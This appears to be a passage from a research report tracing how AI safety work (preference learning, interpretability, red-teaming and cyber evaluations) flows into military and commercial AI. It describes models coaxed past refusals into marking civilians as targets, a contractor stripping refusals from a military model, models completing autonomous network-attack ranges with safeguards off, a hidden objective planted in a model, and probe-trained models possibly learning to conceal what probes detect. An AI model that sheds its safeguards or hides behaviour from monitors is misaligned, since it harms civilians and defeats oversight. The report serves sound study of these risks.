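A more recent study, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), found far fewer refusals. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked models to pick out people and targets in drone and satellite images. It tested 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026). About half complied as soon as the testers asked (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, 2026). A simple change in how the testers presented the task overcame most of the remaining refusals.

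Most of the drone images came from a three-dimensional scene the researchers built of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. Models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. In one exercise, strikes followed the models' reports, and most models carried on after seeing images of the casualties.

The satellite images were real and showed part of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. An American strike there in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, according to Vals AI. Many of the models marked the school as a target.

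The study did not measure how accurate the models would be in a working weapon, whether they would comply with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in real American military systems. The testers asked for information about targets, not for a decision to strike, which models typically refuse to make. So the study is much stronger evidence of which requests models will fulfil than of what an army would gain from them.

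Models refuse many of the veterans' questions but few requests to find targets. This may be because the studies used different models and the veterans deliberately chose questions that would provoke refusals. Developers may also have trained models to avoid certain subjects in conversation, while giving little thought to small, neutral-sounding jobs that form part of an attack. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) offers some support for this second explanation, observing that the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions.

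FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to refuse less, whereas Vals AI wants developers to add safeguards and alignment training against use in autonomous weapons. Preference learning could serve either aim.

### The technique and the values

Safety research can give an army a training technique, the values that developers instil with it, or both. In preference learning, the technique is to collect comparisons, fit a reward model and adjust the main model to score well on it. The values are whatever the judges rewarded, such as declining to discuss bombs. An army that buys an ordinary commercial model gets both.

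Training techniques can also be separated from the values they are used to teach. The military model that FitzGerald and colleagues propose would use the same kinds of training as a civilian one, but without the examples that teach it to refuse soldiers' requests. Anthropic's two limits were values set out in a contract, with no training technique involved.

A military buyer that wants preference learning but not the values taught with it is arguably not receiving safety research, because it discards what the safety team cared about. A researcher who worked on refusals to keep models from helping with violence would hardly recognise a targeting assistant as the product of that work. The buyer also deals with a company that has used preference learning commercially for years, and may have no contact with safety researchers.

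The case for counting military use of preference learning as a transfer of safety research is stronger than the case against. Christiano and colleagues set out to let people communicate complicated goals to a machine. They did not specify whose goals, and an officer's preferences are human preferences too. Preference learning is one of the main ways developers have made language models follow instructions, so the army benefits from the technique, though the refusals hinder it. Under the rule that origin depends on the aim of the original work, a developer that uses preference learning to make a model follow soldiers' instructions is passing safety research to the military, even if it reverses every judgement about what to refuse.

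That conclusion applies only where someone can show that the developer used the technique. FitzGerald and colleagues note that developers also teach refusals by having a model imitate sample answers, and a developer can teach compliance the same way.

The refusals in EdgeRunner 20B are the reverse case, because they carried values into a military product against the buyer's wishes. They are a by-product of OpenAI's safety work, but they do not count as a transfer because EdgeRunner was trying to remove them, not use them. The refusals that survived still affected the product. A researcher who does not want to help armies gets some protection from making values hard to remove, but none from improving a technique that can instil any values.

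### Weapons, vehicles and Chinese military use

There is little evidence that anyone has used preference learning inside a weapon. The best-documented cases involve language models that assist the people who choose targets. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which searches satellite, drone and other data for people and objects of interest, includes Claude. The Brennan Center says the military uses Claude to analyse targets faster, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that American forces had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification".

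OpenAI belongs to a team competing for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's models will turn spoken commands into digital instructions, a use that OpenAI says its policy allows. Preference learning may well help with that job, since it trains models to follow instructions. But Bloomberg does not suggest that anyone used human judgements to teach the drones how to fly or what to attack. In the Army's own experiment with human feedback, Warnell and colleagues taught a program to play bowling.

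Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who now runs the AI company webAI's public-sector division, told Defense One (2026) that military organisations often need something different from models built for billions of users. His company would benefit if the Pentagon agreed. Specialised systems for timing and positioning weapons might owe little to preference learning, because a computer can often check whether a plan works without human feedback.

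The contracts, court records and tests described above concern American forces. How China's armed forces buy and alter preference-trained models is unknown. Press reports in late 2024 described a paper by researchers with links to the Chinese military, who had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, for military use. Developers can do this without any preference data, so the reports do not show that the researchers used preference learning. DeepSeek R1's high answer rate on the veterans' questions doesn't show what the Chinese military uses either, because the test was of a public model.

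### The record for military buyers

The first row covers the sale of general models, an ordinary case of the military adopting commercial technology. Preference learning has a separate row because its origin is different.

| What moved | Giver and recipient | Origin by aim | Origin by funder | Flow | Highest rung shown | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to the Pentagon | Commercial capability | AI companies | None of the four | Deployed | July 2025 agreements; court order; Brennan Center | Which uses matter most to the military |
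| Preference learning, inside those models | Safety researchers, through AI companies, to the Pentagon | Safety, with wider use in mind | AI companies | Safety to military by aim | Deployed, as part of a product | Military use of general models; what is known of their training | How companies train their government versions |
| Risk forecasts | The four companies, to the Pentagon | Unclear | AI companies and the Pentagon | Safety to military, if safety research went into them | None shown | July 2025 agreements | Forecasts delivered in private |
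| Military benchmark datasets and threat briefings | The Pentagon, to the four companies | Military | The Pentagon | Military to safety, only if safety teams used them | None shown | July 2025 agreements | Whether the companies received them, and who used them |
| Request for minimal refusal rates | The Pentagon, to OpenAI | Military | The Pentagon | None of the four | None shown | Disputed contract document; OpenAI's account of a rejected draft | The blacked-out text of the later amendment |
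| Inspect test software | UK AI Security Institute, to EdgeRunner AI | Safety | UK government | Safety to military | Adopted | FitzGerald and colleagues | Whether armed forces rely on the results |
| Direct preference optimization, inside a judge model | The judge's developers, to EdgeRunner AI | Not established | Not established | Safety to military, if traced back to Christiano and colleagues | Adopted | FitzGerald and colleagues | Whether another judge would have done as well |
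| Preference learning in Chinese military systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports of an adapted Llama model | Nearly everything, including classified work |

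## Interpretability: defence funding, safety research and practical use

Preference learning mostly reached the armed forces as part of finished products. Interpretability has a more direct connection with defence, because DARPA has funded research on explaining AI decisions since 2017. DARPA and an AI alignment grant also both helped fund one of the best-known studies of how a language model stores facts.

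### Four ways to look inside a model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Most interpretability methods read or change these lists.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a text mentions a city, and that an activation contains only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. They collect activations from texts with and without cities and fit a formula, which might turn out to be

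score = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

The logistic function converts this score into the probability that the text mentions a city, and it also converts reward-model scores into probabilities. A sentence about Paris with the activation (1.2, 0.3) scores 1.6, which gives a probability of 83%. A sentence about bread with the activation (0.1, 0.6) scores −0.9, which gives 29%.

Probes take little compute, but the model may not use the information a probe finds. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) describes this as a notable weakness of the method.

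A probe also requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds patterns without labels. It is useful because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in an activation, so each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. The autoencoder approximates each activation h as a sum of patterns called features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

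Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in the text. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where ĥ is the approximation. The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one of its commercial models in 2024. The labels are interpretations, and one that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones.

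Causal tracing is a way to find the activations that produce a particular answer. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and researchers record the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", and the probability falls. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one activation, at a single token and layer, to its clean-run value. If the probability falls from 90% to 5% and then recovers to 60%, that activation carries much of what the model needs to give the answer. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information passes.

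Meng and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. They then developed ROME, a method that inserts a false fact by changing the model's weights at that point. After they inserted the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model's output credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy.

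In tests on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 prefer the false fact to the true one every time, and in 96.4% of tests with rephrased prompts. The altered model still preferred the right answer for related subjects in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before any change. Ordinary retraining inserted the facts just as reliably but reduced the score for related subjects to 40.4%.

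Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores facts. Peter Hase and colleagues cast doubt on that in 2023 by showing that tracing results are a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. ROME can therefore edit facts well even if the theory behind it is wrong.

Steering changes an activation while the model is running. In the probe example, adding half the probe's weights, (1, −0.5), to the activation for the bread sentence gives (1.1, 0.1), which scores 1.6, the same as the Paris sentence. This changes only the probe's reading, but if the model then starts to write about cities, the direction also influences its output. When Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model wrote about the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge.

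### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2015, when neural networks were becoming much more accurate but harder to understand. Gunning (2016) told prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the programme was for end users who depend on an AI system's decisions and need to know the reasons for them. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

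*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes two users of AI systems: an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations are false alarms, and an operator who sends out autonomous vehicles and has to judge when to rely on them. The purpose was military from the start, since the Pentagon wanted semi-autonomous systems to "augment warfighter capabilities", although a doctor might ask the same questions of a diagnostic system.

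Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Gunning expected to pay each development team roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, which would total about $9 million to $22 million for all eleven. Some teams altered neural networks to make them learn features people could recognise. Others used simpler models that a person could follow, or treated a system as a black box and fitted an approximate model to its behaviour.

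The programme's greatest success was probably in testing explanations on people, about 12,700 of whom took part in its user studies. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019, summarises the results. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, and the effort of reading them sometimes made people perform worse. In a project with GE Healthcare, radiologists saw examples chosen to show how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

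The programme's managers also reported failures. The psychology team could describe how people explain things but failed to build a computational model of it. The managers dropped their plan to test every system on common problems. They concluded that no single kind of explanation suits all users, and they still wanted better measures of whether an explanation works. One DARPA-funded team compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best.

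Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that many systems that seemed to perform very well were too brittle to explain. They also found that people formed wildly mistaken ideas of how the AI worked, and that these ideas were hard to correct.

### How much of today's interpretability came from it

The clearest link between XAI and later safety research is in the acknowledgements of Meng and colleagues' paper. Two of the researchers had support from XAI and another DARPA programme, and the same two, with a third colleague, had an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. One of the two, David Bau, had helped to develop network dissection, a technique that matches units inside an image network to visible things such as trees. XAI teams also worked on this technique. Money, a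 person and some experience therefore passed from the defence programme into research that alignment funders also wanted.

The ideas have more mixed origins. In their discussion of earlier research, Meng and colleagues connect causal tracing with Judea Pearl's work on indirect effects and with a 2020 study of gender bias in language models, but do not mention XAI. According to Gunning and Aha, Druce's team in the XAI programme had searched for familiar concepts inside a network, then added or removed them to see how the output changed. This closely resembles later methods, but two groups could easily have reached the idea independently.

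Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to model vision. Anthropic and a separate group of safety researchers applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023.

Much of the XAI programme's own work was on explanations for users, an approach that has been heavily criticised. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that popular explanation tools confuse correlation with causation, and can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the outcome. One tool it criticises is LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's responses. The programme did not produce LIME, but DARPA had used it as an example of what it wanted. DARPA now makes a similar complaint in the documents for its next interpretability programme.

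### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body. It argued that models whose outputs nobody can explain are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* points out that the plan recommends actions but does not order them.

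DARPA and the NSF announced the resulting programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, also lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and the intelligence agencies' research arm as sponsors. A workshop in January had brought together eight leading AI companies, which DARPA does not name, and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide for university teams, reports that the participants agreed on 15 research challenges.

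| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find internal causes that predict a model's behaviour | Build models that follow intent and ask for help when unsure | Resist corrupted training data |
| Explain failures that develop slowly, without access to the model's internals | Record where every component came from | Defend against attackers that adapt |
| Automate explanations and verify them | Confine agents to secure environments | Protect groups of agents |
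| Trace how agents plan, remember and use tools | Correct agents while they are working | Secure models that keep learning |
| Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research | Predict performance in the field from tests | Set credible standards for measuring robustness |

DARPA uses "interpretability" broadly. Two of the five challenges in that column, on slow failures and on scientific research, do not require looking inside a model. The challenge on internal causes is much closer to the work of Meng and colleagues. In it, DARPA says that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and praises academic research for beginning to establish causes. It asks for tools that let operators predict and audit a model's behaviour.

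For control, the guide suggests activation steering and representation engineering, a related family of methods for reading and changing what a model represents. Safety researchers did much to popularise both in 2023. The guide cites no particular study, so it shows that DARPA knows of these ideas but not that any military system uses them.

DARPA says it funds the challenges because they "lack immediate commercial payoff" and so are underfunded. That is plausible for some of them, such as stopping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, but less convincing for interpretability as a whole. Dario Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have interpretability researchers. DARPA may be right that companies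 neglect what soldiers need, but it would be wrong to infer that interpretability depends on defence money.

The programme also has aims beyond safety. In *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's press release for the launch, an NSF official says the programme will advance "AI capabilities" for national security. In the same release, DARPA hypothesises that research in these areas can speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. DARPA tells AI companies that taking part will improve their credibility in national security and prepare their systems for future deployment.

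DARPA's call for university teams also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The people who posted it described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use, so safety researchers who read the post could have had little doubt about its purpose. The call described projects of up to a year, worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, though GovSignals gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million, excluding computing costs. Only American universities and military academies can apply, so independent safety groups cannot lead a project. DARPA expects teams to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

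DARPA received nearly 130 responses from universities. In late August 2026 the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first round of applications had closed by then, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gave no date for the next. DARPA's own page still listed no awards in late October. AI Forge is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wants from interpretability, but it is too early to tell whether the programme will deliver it.

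### What interpretability has done for commercial AI

The XAI programme itself produced a modest gain in accuracy. Its Guided Zoom technique checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of visual evidence as it did in training, and can correct the answer if it is not. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains amount to between 11% and 15% fewer errors.

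Interpretability's best-documented influence on language model design began with induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. These parts of a model find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a small puzzle based on this behaviour to find out why state-space models, a faster type of model, were worse at language than standard transformers.

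They found that it was bad at recalling and comparing earlier words, and designed a new layer, H3, to fix this. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers beat a transformer of the same size by 1.0 points of perplexity, or about 5%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Dao and Albert Gu used an induction-head test again in 2023 for Mamba, a successor that matched transformers twice its size. IBM and Nvidia have since released models that use Mamba layers.

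This is a real transfer from safety to capability, but it's easy to exaggerate. State-space models already existed. The researchers used the finding about induction heads to decide what to test for, but they also diagnosed the weakness with a second puzzle that did not come from Anthropic's study, and they did the engineering themselves.

Capability researchers also study the inside of models without help from safety researchers. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues noticed that language models direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Keeping those tokens in memory allowed models to process up to four million tokens, as much as 22 times faster than the usual alternative. The purpose was efficiency, so this is capability research by any definition. OpenAI built a related mechanism into the models it released openly in August 2025.

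Interpretability has also helped developers to correct and train models. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes to find the parts of a model that best indicated whether a statement was true, then steered those parts. The share of truthful answers on a standard test rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, although stronger steering made the model less helpful. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Its version of Google's Gemma model was 58% less likely than the original to make false claims and did as well on standard tests.

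Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its research on probes had informed the probes it now uses in Gemini to detect misuse. Few interpretability methods have such a clear record of use in a commercial product. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it takes far less computation than running a second model on every conversation.

Other results are less encouraging. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and the team made research on autoencoders a lower priority. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, showed that asking a model to behave differently worked better than any of the steering methods tested.

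In a debugging exercise that year, Anthropic had four teams search for an objective it had hidden in a model. Three teams found it. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor the training data, so the exercise does not show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

### Whether to publish

Some safety researchers worried about these uses early on. In April 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, supported interpretability research but urged researchers to keep it private once it could significantly advance capabilities. The same month, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed that researchers first show findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely.

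The disagreement is about whether a given finding will help alignment more than it helps capabilities, which is hard to judge beforehand. The study of induction heads described existing models rather than proposing a new one, so a rule against publishing new designs would not have stopped it. A rule strict enough to do so would also have stopped much of the research that safety teams now build on. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, as Hase and colleagues did with causal tracing.

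The evidence since 2023 mostly favours publishing. Interpretability has contributed to some architectures and training methods, but the measured gains are modest, and capability researchers have made comparable discoveries themselves. The 2025 results suggest that simpler methods are often as good. However, companies keep many of their training methods secret, so the public record may understate interpretability's contribution.

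Two risks have become clearer since then. One is misuse of a published method, as when EdgeRunner AI used interpretability research to remove refusals from its military model. Removing them added no knowledge to the model, so a rule that addresses only faster progress in AI might not have prevented it. The other risk comes from using probes in training. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to hide whatever the probe detects, which would make the probe useless as a safety check. Goodfire's result makes this practice more attractive to other developers, so researchers who publish such a method should also test whether the probe still works after training.

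### The direction by aim and by funder

If we classify research by its aim, safety research on interpretability mostly feeds capability and military programmes. Anthropic's work on induction heads influenced commercial models, DeepMind's probes went into Gemini, and a military supplier used published findings about refusals. XAI counts mainly as military research here, because its purpose was to help analysts and operators use AI.

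If we classify research by its funder, part of the field looks like a recipient of defence support. But this rule can put the same work in both categories, as it does with the work of Meng and colleagues, which both Open Philanthropy and DARPA funded. Meng and colleagues' stated aim was to understand how models store knowledge, which they thought might make models more transparent. That aim fits safety research better than weapons research, but it is closer to basic science than to either.

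AI Forge will make such cases common. If a university team joins the programme to make AI systems safer, and both an army and an independent safety group use its open-source code, the two rules will give opposite results, as they did for the earlier hypothetical defence-funded project. The NSF is a civilian agency, but its involvement doesn't make the funding civilian in purpose, because its announcement gives the programme's purpose as breakthroughs in AI for national security.

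For the interpretability methods in use today, the aim of the research is a better guide to the direction of transfer than its funder. DARPA's support for one influential study does not explain the rise of sparse autoencoders or the use of probes in commercial products, and AI Forge has not yet produced anything. The funder will deserve more weight if AI Forge's challenges begin to determine what university researchers study.

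| What moved | Giver and recipient | Origin by aim | Origin by funder | Flow | Highest rung shown | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research money | DARPA, to Meng and colleagues | Military | DARPA | Military to safety | Adopted | Acknowledgements | The sum, and whether the work would have gone ahead without it |
| Induction heads | Anthropic, to the designers of H3 and Mamba | Safety | AI company | Safety to capability by aim; none of the four by funder | Adopted | Design tests for both models | Private use by AI companies |
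| Guided Zoom | XAI researchers, to image classification | Military | DARPA | None of the four | Adopted | Accuracy figures from Turek | Use in military or commercial products |
| Probes for detecting misuse | Google DeepMind's safety researchers, to Gemini | Safety | AI company | Safety to capability by aim; none of the four by funder | Deployed | Google DeepMind's 2026 report | How much the probes save or prevent |
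| Method for removing refusals | Safety researchers, to EdgeRunner AI | Safety | Not established | Safety to military by aim | Adopted | EdgeRunner's published tests | Whether armed forces use the altered model |
| Steering methods | Safety researchers, to AI Forge | Safety | Mixed | Safety to military by aim | Cited | The programme's guide for universities | Classified research |
| Research money and challenges | AI Forge, to universities | Military, with safety aims | DARPA, NSF and other agencies | Military to safety, if safety researchers take part | None shown | The programme's website and guide | Awards not yet announced |

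## Evaluations and red-teaming: tests that move between safety, industry and defence

Evaluators can test a model's behaviour without looking inside it, and many of their methods are decades older than language models. Armed forces, nuclear engineers and computer-security specialists developed these methods for other systems, and AI researchers kept many of the names.

### What AI testing took from defence and hazardous industries

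In red-teaming, one group plays the enemy to expose weaknesses in another group's plans or systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) begins in the 1960s, when consultants and military staff connected with the RAND Corporation spent weekends playing out Cold War crises. The blue team represented the United States, and the red team represented the Soviet Union, China or a terrorist cell. The players looked for ways to calm a confrontation before it led to nuclear war. After intelligence failures in Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that made red-teaming a formal method of analysis.

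The term "red-teaming" moved from the military to computer security and then to AI, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), a report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology, contained an early proposal to red-team AI systems. It described red-teaming as common in cybersecurity and the military, and suggested exercises like DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which programs attacked and defended software without human help. By 2022 Anthropic was paying people to provoke harmful answers from its language models. A 2023 US presidential order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their red-team safety tests, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

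Red-teaming passed from the military to AI safety indirectly. Security firms had reworked it for decades before AI developers took it up, and the developers would probably have thought of attacking their own models anyway.

System safety has a similar history. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) credit the first formal risk analyses to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that nobody's yearly risk of death from nuclear power should exceed about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. The Pentagon issued a system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. Under it, engineers are to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest.

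Defence buyers also have an established test and evaluation routine. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, including its safety requirements. Validation checks that it does its job where people will use it, without unacceptable risk. Casper and Mindermann borrow both terms for their AI safety agenda.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Civilian industry did at least as much as defence to establish the method. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases from offshore operators. Defence organisations use them to understand how a system's separate risks combine. In AI, Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 included a version called an "affirmative case", and the UK AI Security Institute set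 out its own work on safety cases in August 2024.

### Inspect and the cyber ranges

In May 2024 the institute also released Inspect, free software for testing models. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. The solver can be a single prompt or an agent that runs commands on an isolated computer. The three parts are separate, so a tester can replace the dataset and keep the rest. That made it easy for EdgeRunner AI to use Inspect for its test of how often models refuse soldiers' questions.

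The AI Security Institute tests a more dangerous ability, breaking into a computer network from start to finish without human help, on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

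That network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately included a way in. The institute then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI models.

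| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

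The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Within those limits the result is strong, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

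The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advised on the ranges and reviewed Zero Energy's design, so expertise passed from an intelligence service to a safety institute. The NCSC responded to the results the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which urged organisations to reassess their defences.

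It is less clear whether the tests changed what GCHQ itself can do. The two bodies worked together on a blog post, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, about using AI to strengthen systems, detect intrusions and automate the response. Futurescot reports that the NCSC is also building a national "Cyber Shield" with the science department that houses the institute. According to Expert Insights, Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said AI was helping the government find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. This evidence shows an intelligence service adopting commercial models, but it does not establish that the institute's tests guided the choice.

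The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, also has both safety and security customers. In July 2026 the two bodies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company was due to release the model's weights for anyone to download. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the most recent leading models. That finding could help a safety researcher judge the danger of the release and an intelligence analyst judge how far behind a Chinese developer was.

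### From warning to training target or buyer's guide

A good test of a dangerous ability can also be used to train a model in that ability. A developer could use reinforcement learning to reward a model for each of the 32 steps it completed in The Last Ones, and after enough attempts the model would be a better attacker. The developer would need the range itself or a close copy, so an institute helps such training much less by publishing only scores than by releasing the range.

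OpenAI probably did not train its models on Zero Energy. The range took five months to build, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the models beat it "the first time we tested". The models may have been trained on similar ranges, as companies disclose too little about such training to rule this out.

Developers train models on the results of some safety tests. Red-teamers collect prompts that produce harmful answers so that developers can use them to improve the model's safeguards, although a model trained on a test's own prompts will look safer than it is. Safety material can also get into training data by accident. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had learned from published transcripts of one of the company's safety experiments, and sometimes hallucinated details from the experiment's fictional scenario. Neither example shows a developer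 using a safety test to make a model more dangerous. Whether any developer has done so should be recorded as "unknown", because a company that did would have little reason to announce it.

There is better evidence that a test can help buyers choose a model. A potential attacker can learn from the Zero Energy results which model works, how long an attack takes and what it costs. A military customer may also be able to get a version with fewer safeguards, since Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permits offensive cyber operations.

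In August 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US defence contractor, published *The Offensive Frontier*, which ranks 18 American and Chinese models on a "Cyber Weapon Index". Half of each model's score measures how well it finds flaws in software. The other half measures how far it gets through an attack on a realistic company network, from first scanning the target to taking control, with and without stolen passwords. Booz Allen scores this progress from the network's logs rather than the model's own account. Claude Mythos scored 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the attack, which gives an index of 80. It was the only model to complete the whole attack, but all but one of the others got into the network.

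Booz Allen recommends that the United States use AI to gain a lasting advantage in both cyberattack and defence. It also wants continuous testing of models around the world as an early warning. The same measurements would serve both purposes. However, the company presents its method as new and criticises existing benchmarks, so the resemblance to the institute's ranges does not prove a transfer. The ranking may be a poor guide for buyers. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap added software, which connects a model to tools and memory, closed the gap between the leader and the rest.

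Testing tools can spread more directly than test scores. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, some run with software "originally designed for red teaming" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers gained speed and scale, but the NCSC said the tools gave them no new abilities and they exploited no new weaknesses. Although these tools came from computer security, not AI safety research, the case is a warning to any safety group that plans to publish a working attack agent along with its test.

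### When a safety score measures general ability

Some tests may produce a capability gain even when no one misuses them, because a model can improve its score simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined the safety benchmarks of the time for this problem. The researchers combined each model's results on standard ability tests into a single capabilities score, then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also did better on each safety benchmark.

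A rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. The usual formula, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety test, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. If they rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on the safety test, the sum is 26 and ρ is −0.3. The first test would tell a buyer little that an ability test had not already shown.

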